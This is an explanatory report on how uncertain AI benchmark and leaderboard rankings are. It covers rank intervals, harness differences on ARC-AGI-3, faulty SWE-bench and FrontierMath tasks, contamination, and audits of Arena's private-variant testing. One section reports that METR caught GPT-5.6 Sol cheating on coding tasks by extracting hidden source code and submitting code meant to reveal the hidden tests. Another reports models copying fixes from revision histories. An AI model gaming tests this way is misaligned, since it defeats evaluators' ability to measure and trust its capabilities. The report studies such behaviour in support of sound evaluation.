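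The size of the tier also depends on the width of the rank intervals. On SWE-bench Verified, the leading tier has 15 entries with 90% intervals instead of 80%, 24 with 95% intervals, and 29 with 99% intervals. The finding that thirteen models tied for first is therefore much less stable than the finding that the top score is about a point too high. The size of that correction also depends partly on the number of tasks per draw. With 12 tasks per draw instead of 268, the correction at rank 1 would be 1.91 points. On all 14 benchmarks, the researchers' chosen draw size gave the smallest correction of the six sizes they compared.

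None of these versions corrects for faulty tasks, randomness in a model's answers, or luck from before a model reached the leaderboard, such as when a developer privately tests several variants and submits the highest-scoring one.

### Testing many pairs at once

The winner's curse affects the top score. A related problem arises when someone tests which models on a leaderboard really differ. Nine models form 36 pairs. If all nine were equally good and an analyst tested each pair with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an average of 1.8 pairs would appear to differ by chance.

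Analysts deal with this by making each test stricter, often with Holm's method. Each gap has a p-value, the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if the two models were equally good. The analyst sorts the 36 p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest has to be below 0.05/36, the next below 0.05/35, and so on. Once a p-value is not below its threshold, the analyst treats that gap and all the remaining ones as unproven.

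*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper on a free software tool of the same name, applied Holm's method to the scores of nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The scores, taken from a table in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, ranged from 69.4% to 89.9%. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after the correction: Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B's lead of 1.0 over Nemotron-4 340B, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's lead of 1.3 over Llama 3 8B. Even with that many questions, the test could not establish which of the top two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, was better.

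These three results are close, however. By the ordinary formula, each gap has a p-value of about 0.02 or 0.03, so each would count as significant if it were the only comparison. Chandrahas had only the total scores, so could not compare the models question by question, and therefore calls three an upper bound. If the models' answers were correlated at just 0.3, a paired comparison would separate all three pairs even after Holm's correction. Publishing the individual answers would settle whether it does. It is also unclear whether all nine scores came from the same test set-up, and no statistical correction can fix a difference in set-up.

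### Giving each model a range of ranks

Pairwise tests can also produce rank intervals. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) tests each model against every other, applies Holm's correction, and counts the significant wins and losses. If two of ten models are significantly better than model X and five are significantly worse, X's rank interval runs from third to fifth.

This method is more cautious than the bootstrap and has a firmer guarantee. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations with tied models, its intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time, compared with 66% for bootstrap intervals. Without ties, both methods succeeded at least 98% of the time. The standard for ties is demanding. If five models are exactly equal at the top, for example, each one's interval has to include all of the first five places.

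The result is a reason for caution about bootstrap rank intervals in general, but it does not refute *SOTA or Luck?*, which uses smaller draws to handle ties. That paper also presents its 80% intervals as a summary of the draws and does not claim that they contain the true ranks. Either method shows roughly how unstable a ranking is, but the pairwise tests are better for a reader who needs a stated limit on the risk of error, for instance to defend a purchasing decision.

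Arena already publishes a range of ranks for each model. When Neuhof and Benjamini applied their method to 45 models in Arena's voting data, about half of their ranges matched Arena's and the rest were wider.

What counts as one observation can matter more than which interval method is used. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) examined 15 models' answers to 100 questions in each of 57 MMLU subjects. Each question appeared in 100 wordings, which gave 570,000 answers per model. The models were in a clear order when every answer was treated as a separate observation. But when each subject's average was treated as one observation, leaving only 57 per model, many of the rank intervals overlapped and three different models could have been fourth.

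The average scores were the same in both analyses, but only the second shows which model would probably be better on new subjects. Chandrahas treated MMLU's questions as independent, so some of the five gaps that passed might not persist on new subjects.

With 570,000 answers, however, even a trivial gap between two models becomes statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting an indifference margin, such as two points, and testing whether the gap is larger than that. Under this rule, two models can share a place in the ranking even if the difference between them is statistically significant.

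### A benchmark for German public offices

Few leaderboards report how many of their ranks are reliable. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) did so in *MÖVE* for a benchmark they built at Bundesdruckerei, Germany's federal printing company, to help public offices choose models. They scored 39 models on three kinds of work in German, calculated 95% confidence intervals, and counted two models as distinguishable if their intervals did not overlap.

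| Task | Neighbouring pairs that differ clearly | Models level with the leader, including it |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 7 of 38 | 1 |
| Answering questions | 2 of 38 | 16 |
| Extracting topics | 1 of 38 | 7 |

These counts look worse than they might for two reasons. First, requiring confidence intervals not to overlap is a stricter test than a paired comparison, so some of the remaining pairs may also differ. Second, neighbouring models are the hardest to separate. The 39 models' question-answering scores ran from 0.49 to 0.70, so the average gap between neighbours was less than 0.006, while the typical confidence interval was 0.028 wide. Adding models to a leaderboard will almost always reduce the share of neighbours that differ clearly, even if the test is just as precise.

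Knowing how many models are level with the leader is more useful to a public office than knowing their exact order. Mistral Large 3 was clearly best at summarising, but the top 16 models were level at answering questions, so Dalerci and colleagues advise choosing among them on other grounds, such as energy use or how much the developer discloses.

### Large gaps survive

When the order of neighbouring models is uncertain, a benchmark can still separate models whose scores are far apart. On MÖVE's question-answering test, the distance between the best and worst models was nearly eight times the width of a typical confidence interval, so the test could reliably separate strong models from middling and weak ones. On MMLU, the 33 pairs of models whose differences remained significant after Chandrahas's correction were all at least 1.5 points apart. SWE-bench Verified's 173 entries fell into 15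 tiers, and still formed eight at the 99% level.

Some leaders are also clear. In *SOTA or Luck?*, the top model on the pooled LiveBench tasks came first in 99% of the draws. It was alone in its tier at the 95% level but shared it with five others at 99%. The lead on Tau2 Telecom was less secure, with the top model first in 94% of the draws but in only 76% when the researchers allowed for similarities between tasks of the same type.

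Rank intervals can reveal a difference that an average score hides. Neuhof and Benjamini examined 44 prediction programs on 51 sets of tabular data. The leaderboard's overall ratings placed one version of the simple nearest-neighbours method above five other programs. But the rank intervals showed that every version of the method was consistently among the worst across the datasets, so a user with new data of the same kind could safely rule the method out.

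## How test set-up and faulty questions change a score

Margins of error and rank intervals account for luck in the choice of tasks. They assume that the questions are sound and that every model was tested under the same conditions, but published scores often violate both assumptions. The best evidence comes from repeating tests on the same model while changing something else, such as the harness, the scoring rule or the questions.

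### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. A model gets no instructions and has to discover each game's rules and goal by playing. Its score depends on how efficiently it uses its moves compared with human players. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same set of games.

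The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. It supplies all the information needed to solve a game, but the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation grows long, it replaces older material with a summary, which is called compaction. OpenAI designed both features for its own models.

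OpenAI had already shown why this matters with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and switching on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth.

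ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. Four appear here, with each run's cost rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
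| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. Switching harnesses changed the score by 35.9 points at maximum effort and 80.5 points at low effort. Effort made a large difference on the Standard harness and almost none on the other.

OpenAI claimed in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". Its results table put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI explained in a footnote that Astra had used OpenAI's own harness, with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance". But TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had repeated the comparison without the caveat. On the Standard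 harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

A different harness may help Claude Opus 5 just as much. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims a 99.95% score for Opus 5 with its own harness. TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Both companies are promoting their own tools, and their harnesses may give the model more help than the Provider Adapter does. If the results hold up, however, most of the 70-point gap between Astra and Opus 5 in OpenAI's table is due to the harness.

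ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which set-up deserves more weight. ARC Prize wants a shared interface to compare companies' models on equal terms, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI recommends the settings that its products use. A shared harness may still put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, because OpenAI trains them to work with their earlier reasoning available and the Standard harness removes it. But if every company brings its own harness, nobody can tell how much of a lead comes from the model. The 62.7% is therefore the better figure for comparing Astra with a rival. A developer who plans to build on OpenAI's service can switch on both features and may learn more from the 99.9%. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

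The claim that Astra matched human efficiency also depends on the harness. ARC Prize found that Astra, run with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress and said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside a benchmark.

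### Three time horizons from one set of runs

A score can also change without anyone running the model again. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

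Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it submitted partial work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same harness. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

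| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer notes that Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the usual rule, which does not count cheating as success. Counting it as success would make Sol's estimate about 24 times as high.

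METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what Sol can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. This method also depends on METR catching every attempt. Discarding the attempts leaves no data on several of the longest tasks, which reveal the most about a strong model. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure. METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores OpenAI shared and the long-term trend, to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

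### How many questions are faulty

Faulty questions can lower every model's score. Audits of them are easy to misread because auditors often start with the questions that look most suspicious. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported serious faults in at least 59.4% of the tasks audited, but the audit covered only 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose those 138 because its o3 model did not consistently solve them over 64 attempts, and tasks with broken tests are more likely to fall into that group.

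The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the full set. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each audited task. In 49 cases, the tests required a particular implementation. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In another 26 cases, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The true share of faulty tasks could be higher than 16%, since OpenAI did not review the other 362. Those tasks evidently accept some correct solutions, but they may also accept wrong ones, a fault that an audit of tasks a model failed is unlikely to reveal.

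OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. The audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, used an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI closely reviewed only the flagged tasks, once with AI agents and a researcher who made the final judgement, and once with five engineers per task.

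| Audit | Tasks in the set | Tasks reviewed closely | Judged faulty | Share of reviewed tasks | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, agents and researcher | 731 | 286 | 200 | 69.9% | 27.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, engineers | 731 | 286 | 249 | 87.1% | 34.1% |

OpenAI's widely quoted figure of about 30% faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro is a share of the whole set, but its 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified is not. Comparing the two would make the older benchmark look twice as bad, even though the audits found a smaller share of faulty tasks in it. The 30% is also partly a matter of judgement, because the agents and the engineers disagreed about 49 tasks' worth of faults.

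Epoch AI's correction covered all of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The number rose after human review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, the hardest tier, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven, together 38% of the original 50.

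The corrected version of FrontierMath raised all models' scores but left their rankings mostly unchanged, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied. Faulty questions can therefore badly distort a benchmark's estimate of what models can do and still leave it useful for ranking them. Comparing a score on the old version with one on the corrected version does not measure progress.

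### Remembered and copied answers

If the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified were all impossible, no model could legitimately score much above 84%. In February 2026, the best score was already 80.9%, and OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. The cause was probably contamination, which means that test questions or answers were in the model's training data. In its reasoning on one task, GPT-5.2 mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task did not state, and it correctly recalled which software release had introduced that parameter.

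To look for contamination elsewhere, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns about each task. All three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so after seeing only a task's identification number. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the benchmark, but it doesn't show how much the exposure raised any model's score. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to its tasks, and stopped reporting scores on it.

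Models can also find answers during the test. Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI's audit because some models copied fixes from the projects' revision histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The coding company Cursor measured the effect by blocking the history and restricting internet access, and Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% (Hyrax, 2026). Cursor classed 63% of the model's successes in the unrestricted test as retrieved answers, but the score fell by only 14 points, so Opus 4.8 could apparently have solved most of those tasks without looking up the answers. Cursor sells a competing model, but it reported a similar drop for its own.

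### What a new index version changes

Scores on a composite index can change when its publisher replaces the tests in it. The Decoder reported that when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index in January 2026, the top score was 50, compared with 73 on the previous version. The scores fell because the new tests were harder.

The order of models can change too. OpenAI gave scores on version 4.1.1 in its September launch table. Within days, Artificial Analysis had moved to version 4.3 and published new scores for the same models.

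| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 |

Scores are comparable only within a column. On version 4.1.1, Astra was fourth of these five and barely ahead of Sol, the model it replaced. On version 4.3, it tied for first and led Sol by six points. Version 4.3 added a harder edition of Terminal-Bench and replaced a test of banking support with AutomationBench, which covers office workflows. Astra had done worse than Sol on banking support, according to TNW, and it came first on both of the new tests. Artificial Analysis said it had planned the changes for version 5 but made them early to reduce gaming and keep the index difficult.

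The total score also depends on how much weight each test gets. Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 7.1 points on the new Terminal-Bench, which counts for 10% of version 4.3, so this lead adds 0.7 points to Astra's total. At a weight of 20%, it would add 1.4 points, enough to break a tie between two models at 53. A company that mainly wants help with coding could reasonably choose the higher weight.

Artificial Analysis changed the weights again in version 5. It raised coding and science from 20% to 25% each and removed SciCode, a coding test on which Fable 5.1 had beaten Astra. Google's October launch table lists Astra at 57 on version 5.0. Astra's score thus went from 61 to 53 to 57 in under two months, and a chart joining those scores would wrongly suggest that the model got worse and then partly recovered.

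Changes to the graders matter less, at least in this index. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1.1 in August, it upgraded the AI models that grade some of its tests. Scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same.

### The wording of the prompt and the order of the answers

Small changes in presentation can also reorder models. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani et al., 2024) changed the format of multiple-choice tests such as MMLU but kept the content of the questions the same. Changing the order of the answer options, or the method for determining which one a model chose, moved some models by up to eight places in the ranking. Those models are now old, and the effect may be smaller for current ones, but the result still shows that a multiple-choice score partly measures how well a model handles the format. Averaging results over many wordings of each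 question, as in the MMLU data that Neuhof and Benjamini analysed, makes a ranking depend less on any one wording.

On open-ended tasks, a prompt can reveal what the graders value. When OpenAI tested Astra on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, it added a message similar to one in its coding product. The message instructed Astra to avoid unnecessary test files, follow the project's conventions and aim for "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI disclosed the message and said that it had not optimised it for the benchmark. Astra scored 64.5% on the extended version and Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9%, so even a small effect from the message could decide which model came first. METR also suspects that the wording of its instructions affects how often a model cheats.

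### Two sets of results on Terminal-Bench 4.0

OpenAI, a developer, and Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, both published scores for four models on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Their results show how much test set-up choices matter.

| Model | OpenAI's table | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 59.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 49.0% |
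| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 39.9% |

The models rank in the same order in both tests, but Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is 2.1 points in OpenAI's table and 7.1 in Artificial Analysis's. Both OpenAI models scored higher in the independent test, though Astra only slightly, and both Anthropic models scored lower. The harness may be one reason. Artificial Analysis switched to mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that works with any company's model, according to an archived copy of its announcement at The Code. OpenAI may also have taken the Claude figures in its table from Anthropic, since some of its other Claude scores follow test set-ups from Anthropic's system card.

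Chance could explain the differences too. The benchmark has only 66 tasks, so Astra's two scores differ by less than one task and Fable 5.1's by about two and a half. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary between runs on 500 tasks. On 66 tasks, that variation would amount to a standard deviation of roughly 2 to 5 points. Artificial Analysis averaged three runs, which reduces the noise in its scores.

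Published figures can also change after a launch. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found five altered results. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model version, the harness and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, which supplies AI training data, said such late changes were routine and proposed that companies state what changed whenever they revise a score.

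### What to publish with a score

Before comparing two scores, a reader needs to know the following about each:

- **The model and its settings.** This includes the exact version and the level of reasoning effort. OpenAI's launch table gives each model's highest score at any effort, which favours lucky runs in the same way as picking the top model on a leaderboard.
- **The harness and prompt.** The tester should say what the model could remember, which tools it had, how much time it got and whether it could reach the internet or a project's revision history.
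- **The questions.** A score needs the benchmark's version, the number of tasks and the part of the set used. Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3's public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones with the official harness. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that Astra's system card did not even give the number of items in OpenAI's internal hallucination test.
- **The scoring.** For a test that an AI model marks, the tester should name the grader. For any test that a model can cheat on, the tester should give the number of suspected attempts and the score under each way of counting them.
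- **The source and date.** The publisher should say who ran each model, how many times and when, and mark any figure copied from another company.

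## What audits of the Arena leaderboard found

Arena has no answer key, so it avoids the faulty tests that distort some fixed benchmarks. Its scores depend on who votes, which models voters see and which versions developers submit. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) wrote that investors were in effect using Arena's scores to judge billions of dollars of investment. *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), a note from the bank MUFG, lists only ranks and names, so its readers learn which model came first but not by how much.

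### How votes become scores

Arena's visitors, who vote between two anonymous answers, can also declare a tie. Ranking the models by their share of wins would flatter any model that had mostly met weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives every model a strength, π, and sets the chance that model A beats model B at:

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

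A model with three times its opponent's strength should win 75% of the time. Arena's software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes together, which lets it compare two models that have never met, through the opponents they share. It then puts the strengths on a scale borrowed from chess, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The gap is A's score minus B's. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had 9.24 million votes on 427 models and ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points. The table converts Carbon's lead over five other models into the share of votes it is expected to win against each, counting a tie as half a win.

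| Opponent | Score | Carbon's lead | Carbon's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) | 1,520 | 7 | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (10th) | 1,501 | 26 | 53.7% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1,481 | 46 | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,436 | 91 | 62.8% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | 222 | 78.2% |

A model with a 30-point lead, which is larger than the gap between first and tenth place, wins only about 54% of the time. According to Arena, MiMo-V2.6-Pro costs a tenth as much as the leading models, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash costs a hundredth as much. Voters should still prefer MiMo's answer to Carbon's about 43% of the time, and DeepSeek's answer to Carbon's about 37% of the time.

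Carbon's lead over Argon is also unsteady. It was 5 points four days earlier, and on software prompts alone, first and second place were 1 point apart. Arena publishes a 95% margin of error with each score. In a mid-November view that leaves out ties, which widens the gaps between scores, Google's top two models scored 1,550 ± 13, from 3,309 votes, and 1,547 ± 7, from 15,792 votes. Either could have been anywhere from first to third, and a Meta model in third place could have been first. Even a model with 64,350 votes had a margin of 4 points. By the sample-size formula used earlier for benchmark tasks, distinguishing a 51% win rate from an even match takes nearly 20,000 direct votes between the two models.

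### Correcting for length and formatting

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or better laid out. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started Arena, introduced a correction called style control in August of that year. It measures how the two answers in each vote differ in length, number of headings, amount of bold text and number of lists. It estimates how much each difference sways voters in general at the same time as it estimates the models' strengths. The resulting scores exclude the estimated effects of length and formatting.

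Style control changed the rankings of well-known models. On a subset of hard prompts, it moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie for first place with a version of GPT-4o and raised Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to third. Three months later, an experimental Gemini model tied with GPT-4o for first place, based on more than 6,000 votes. It won half of its matches against GPT-4o and 62% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Google's new experimental Gemini model leads AI rankings until you strip away the formatting* reported that the model lost its first-place position under style control.

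Both the original and style-controlled rankings are imperfect. Style control can penalize a model for longer answers even when the extra length contains what the visitor needed. It also doesn't adjust for flattery or a chatty tone, since it counts only the four features. A model that falls sharply under style control has probably won many of its votes on presentation, which is useful to know before choosing it for work where presentation matters little.

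### The case of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. A different model with almost the same name, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, had already placed near the top of the Arena leaderboard. In a statement on 8 April, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the ranked version to suit human preferences. Arena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results for public review, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and said it would update its rules.

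The downloadable version did much worse. In November 2026 it ranked 260th of 427 models. Newer models account for much of its distance from the top, so it is fairer to compare it with models of its own time. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o ranked 101st, and a DeepSeek model from the same month ranked 177th. Voters' preferences put the downloadable version about level with its predecessor, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was released the year before and appears twice, at 252nd and 255th.

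Visitors' votes reflected a real preference for the experimental model's answers, and the margin of error on its score would also have been correct. But people mistakenly read the score as a measure of a different product, which Arena had not tested.

There is little evidence of how the episode changed opinion of Meta. Arena's public rebuke is one sign, since a leaderboard seldom criticises a company that supplies it with models. Researchers who audited Arena later that month described the labs' conduct on the leaderboard, Meta's included, as "undoubtedly a new low for the AI research field". Both reactions came from specialists with a stake in the matter, and neither shows what customers or the public thought. Arena's later rankings, such as fourth place for Meta's Muse Wonder in November 2026, can't show whether Meta lost trust, because voters don't know whose answer they are reading.

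### Private tests and the choice of the best variant

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited Arena using several data sources, which covered about 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclosed this. They began the study after noticing that Arena was showing one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals' models.

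*The Leaderboard Illusion* is best known for finding that a developer could enter unreleased models under code names, watch the votes and publish only the model that did best. To count these models, the researchers collected about 5,800 votes from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had developed them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta before the release of Llama 4, 10 to Google and one to the start-up Reka, and found none from academic labs. Another 16 Meta variants were on Arena's leaderboard for images. The counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about its developer, and the period probably makes Meta look unusual because it coincided with Meta's launch. The abstract of the paper's later conference version keeps the figure of 27 but attributes it to "one provider" without naming Meta.

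Arena, then called LMArena, answered each charge in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It did not dispute the count of Meta's variants, but it denied that the policy was secret, pointing to rules it had published in March 2024 for testing unreleased models. It also said that any developer could enter as many variants as its capacity allowed. By its own count, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

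The data don't show whether Arena favoured the big labs. Large companies may have run more tests because they asked for more, and neither side published a record of requests that Arena turned down. But Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may test several variants, which suggests the old policy was unclear on this point. If so, a small lab could easily have missed the option, which Meta used 27 times.

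The two sides disagree most about how much private testing raises a score. Part of the gain is the winner's curse described earlier. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect, and their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. These figures can't both describe the same simulation, because more variants should give a larger gain. LMArena objected that the result depended on how much the simulated variants differed, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived.

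LMArena's figure is plausible as the effect of luck alone. At about 3,000 votes, today's scores have a margin of error of 13 points (a standard error of 6.6). The best of 27 equally good variants would then score about 13 points too high on average, which is worth an extra 2% of votes. That is small but larger than Carbon's lead over Argon.

Singh and colleagues also ran a live test in March 2025, entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

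The margin of error on each of those gaps is roughly 30 points. LMArena was therefore right that the 17-point gap between the identical copies was noise, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from that noise, as the researchers said. The 38-point gap between the different versions is slightly larger than chance would usually produce. This kind of gain doesn't fade as votes accumulate, because voters actually prefer one version.

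LMArena considers private testing a benefit because it helps a developer find its best model, which the public then gets. The argument holds if the developer releases the version that won and if Arena's voters want what the developer's customers want. Llama 4 Maverick did not meet the first condition. Even when both conditions hold, the rank measures one chosen model and is weaker evidence about the lab. In another of the paper's simulations, a developer whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger rival because it could pick the best of several models while the rival entered only one.

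Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit private tests, for example to three at a time. LMArena continued to publish results only for models the public can use. It agreed to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 votes after release, if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The label will help, but it won't apply to a developer that tests exactly 10 variants. And if Arena pools the old votes with the new, a score that was 11 points too high after 3,000 votes would still be nearly 7 points too high after 2,000 more.

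### Which models get the votes

Arena shows some models more often than others. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%. A single model from either company appeared in up to 34% of all votes on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for a Reka model.

The first version of this charge put the share of open models at 8.8%. LMArena called that figure badly wrong because it left out models such as Llama and Gemma, whose weights anyone can download, and put the share of all open models at 40.9%. The revised paper separates models with downloadable weights (29.7%) from fully open-source models (8.9%). Together they make 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

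They also agree that sampling is unequal. LMArena says that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that this is in its policy. The researchers reply that Arena's founders had proposed a rule that sends votes to the pairs whose result is least certain. That rule would produce a more accurate ranking with the same number of votes. Showing a model more often narrows the margin of error on its score and gives the developer more prompts to learn from, but it doesn't raise the score.

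The charge about removing models has stronger support. Arena's code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, most without notice. LMArena did not dispute the number and promised to mark retired models. Arena had removed 89% of fully open-source models and 88% of those with downloadable weights, moderately more than the 80% of proprietary models it had removed.

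Removing AI models from the leaderboard matters because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that the contest stays the same. If Tom beats Susan at chess and Susan beats Ronald at chess, Tom would probably beat Ronald too, but those results don't show who would win at tennis. Arena's contest has also changed, as the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model removed early therefore earned its score mostly on English prompts.

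The researchers simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task. Halfway through, most of the votes switched from one kind to the other. When one model was removed at that point, the final ranking changed. In a second simulation, with seven models, four were ranked in the wrong place when each model met only a few of the others. The simulations show that removing models can distort a ranking under unfavourable conditions, but they don't show that Arena's real ranking was wrong, or by how much. Testing that would require bringing retired models back and collecting new votes on them.

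### Training on Arena's prompts

A developer that runs its own model receives every prompt that Arena sends to it. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues tested whether training on such data could raise a model's performance. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of Arena data in the training mix. An AI judge then compared the copies' answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts taken from Arena.

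| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the 112% gain in the paper's abstract. Scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, did not improve, so the copies had become better at answering Arena-style prompts without improving in general knowledge.

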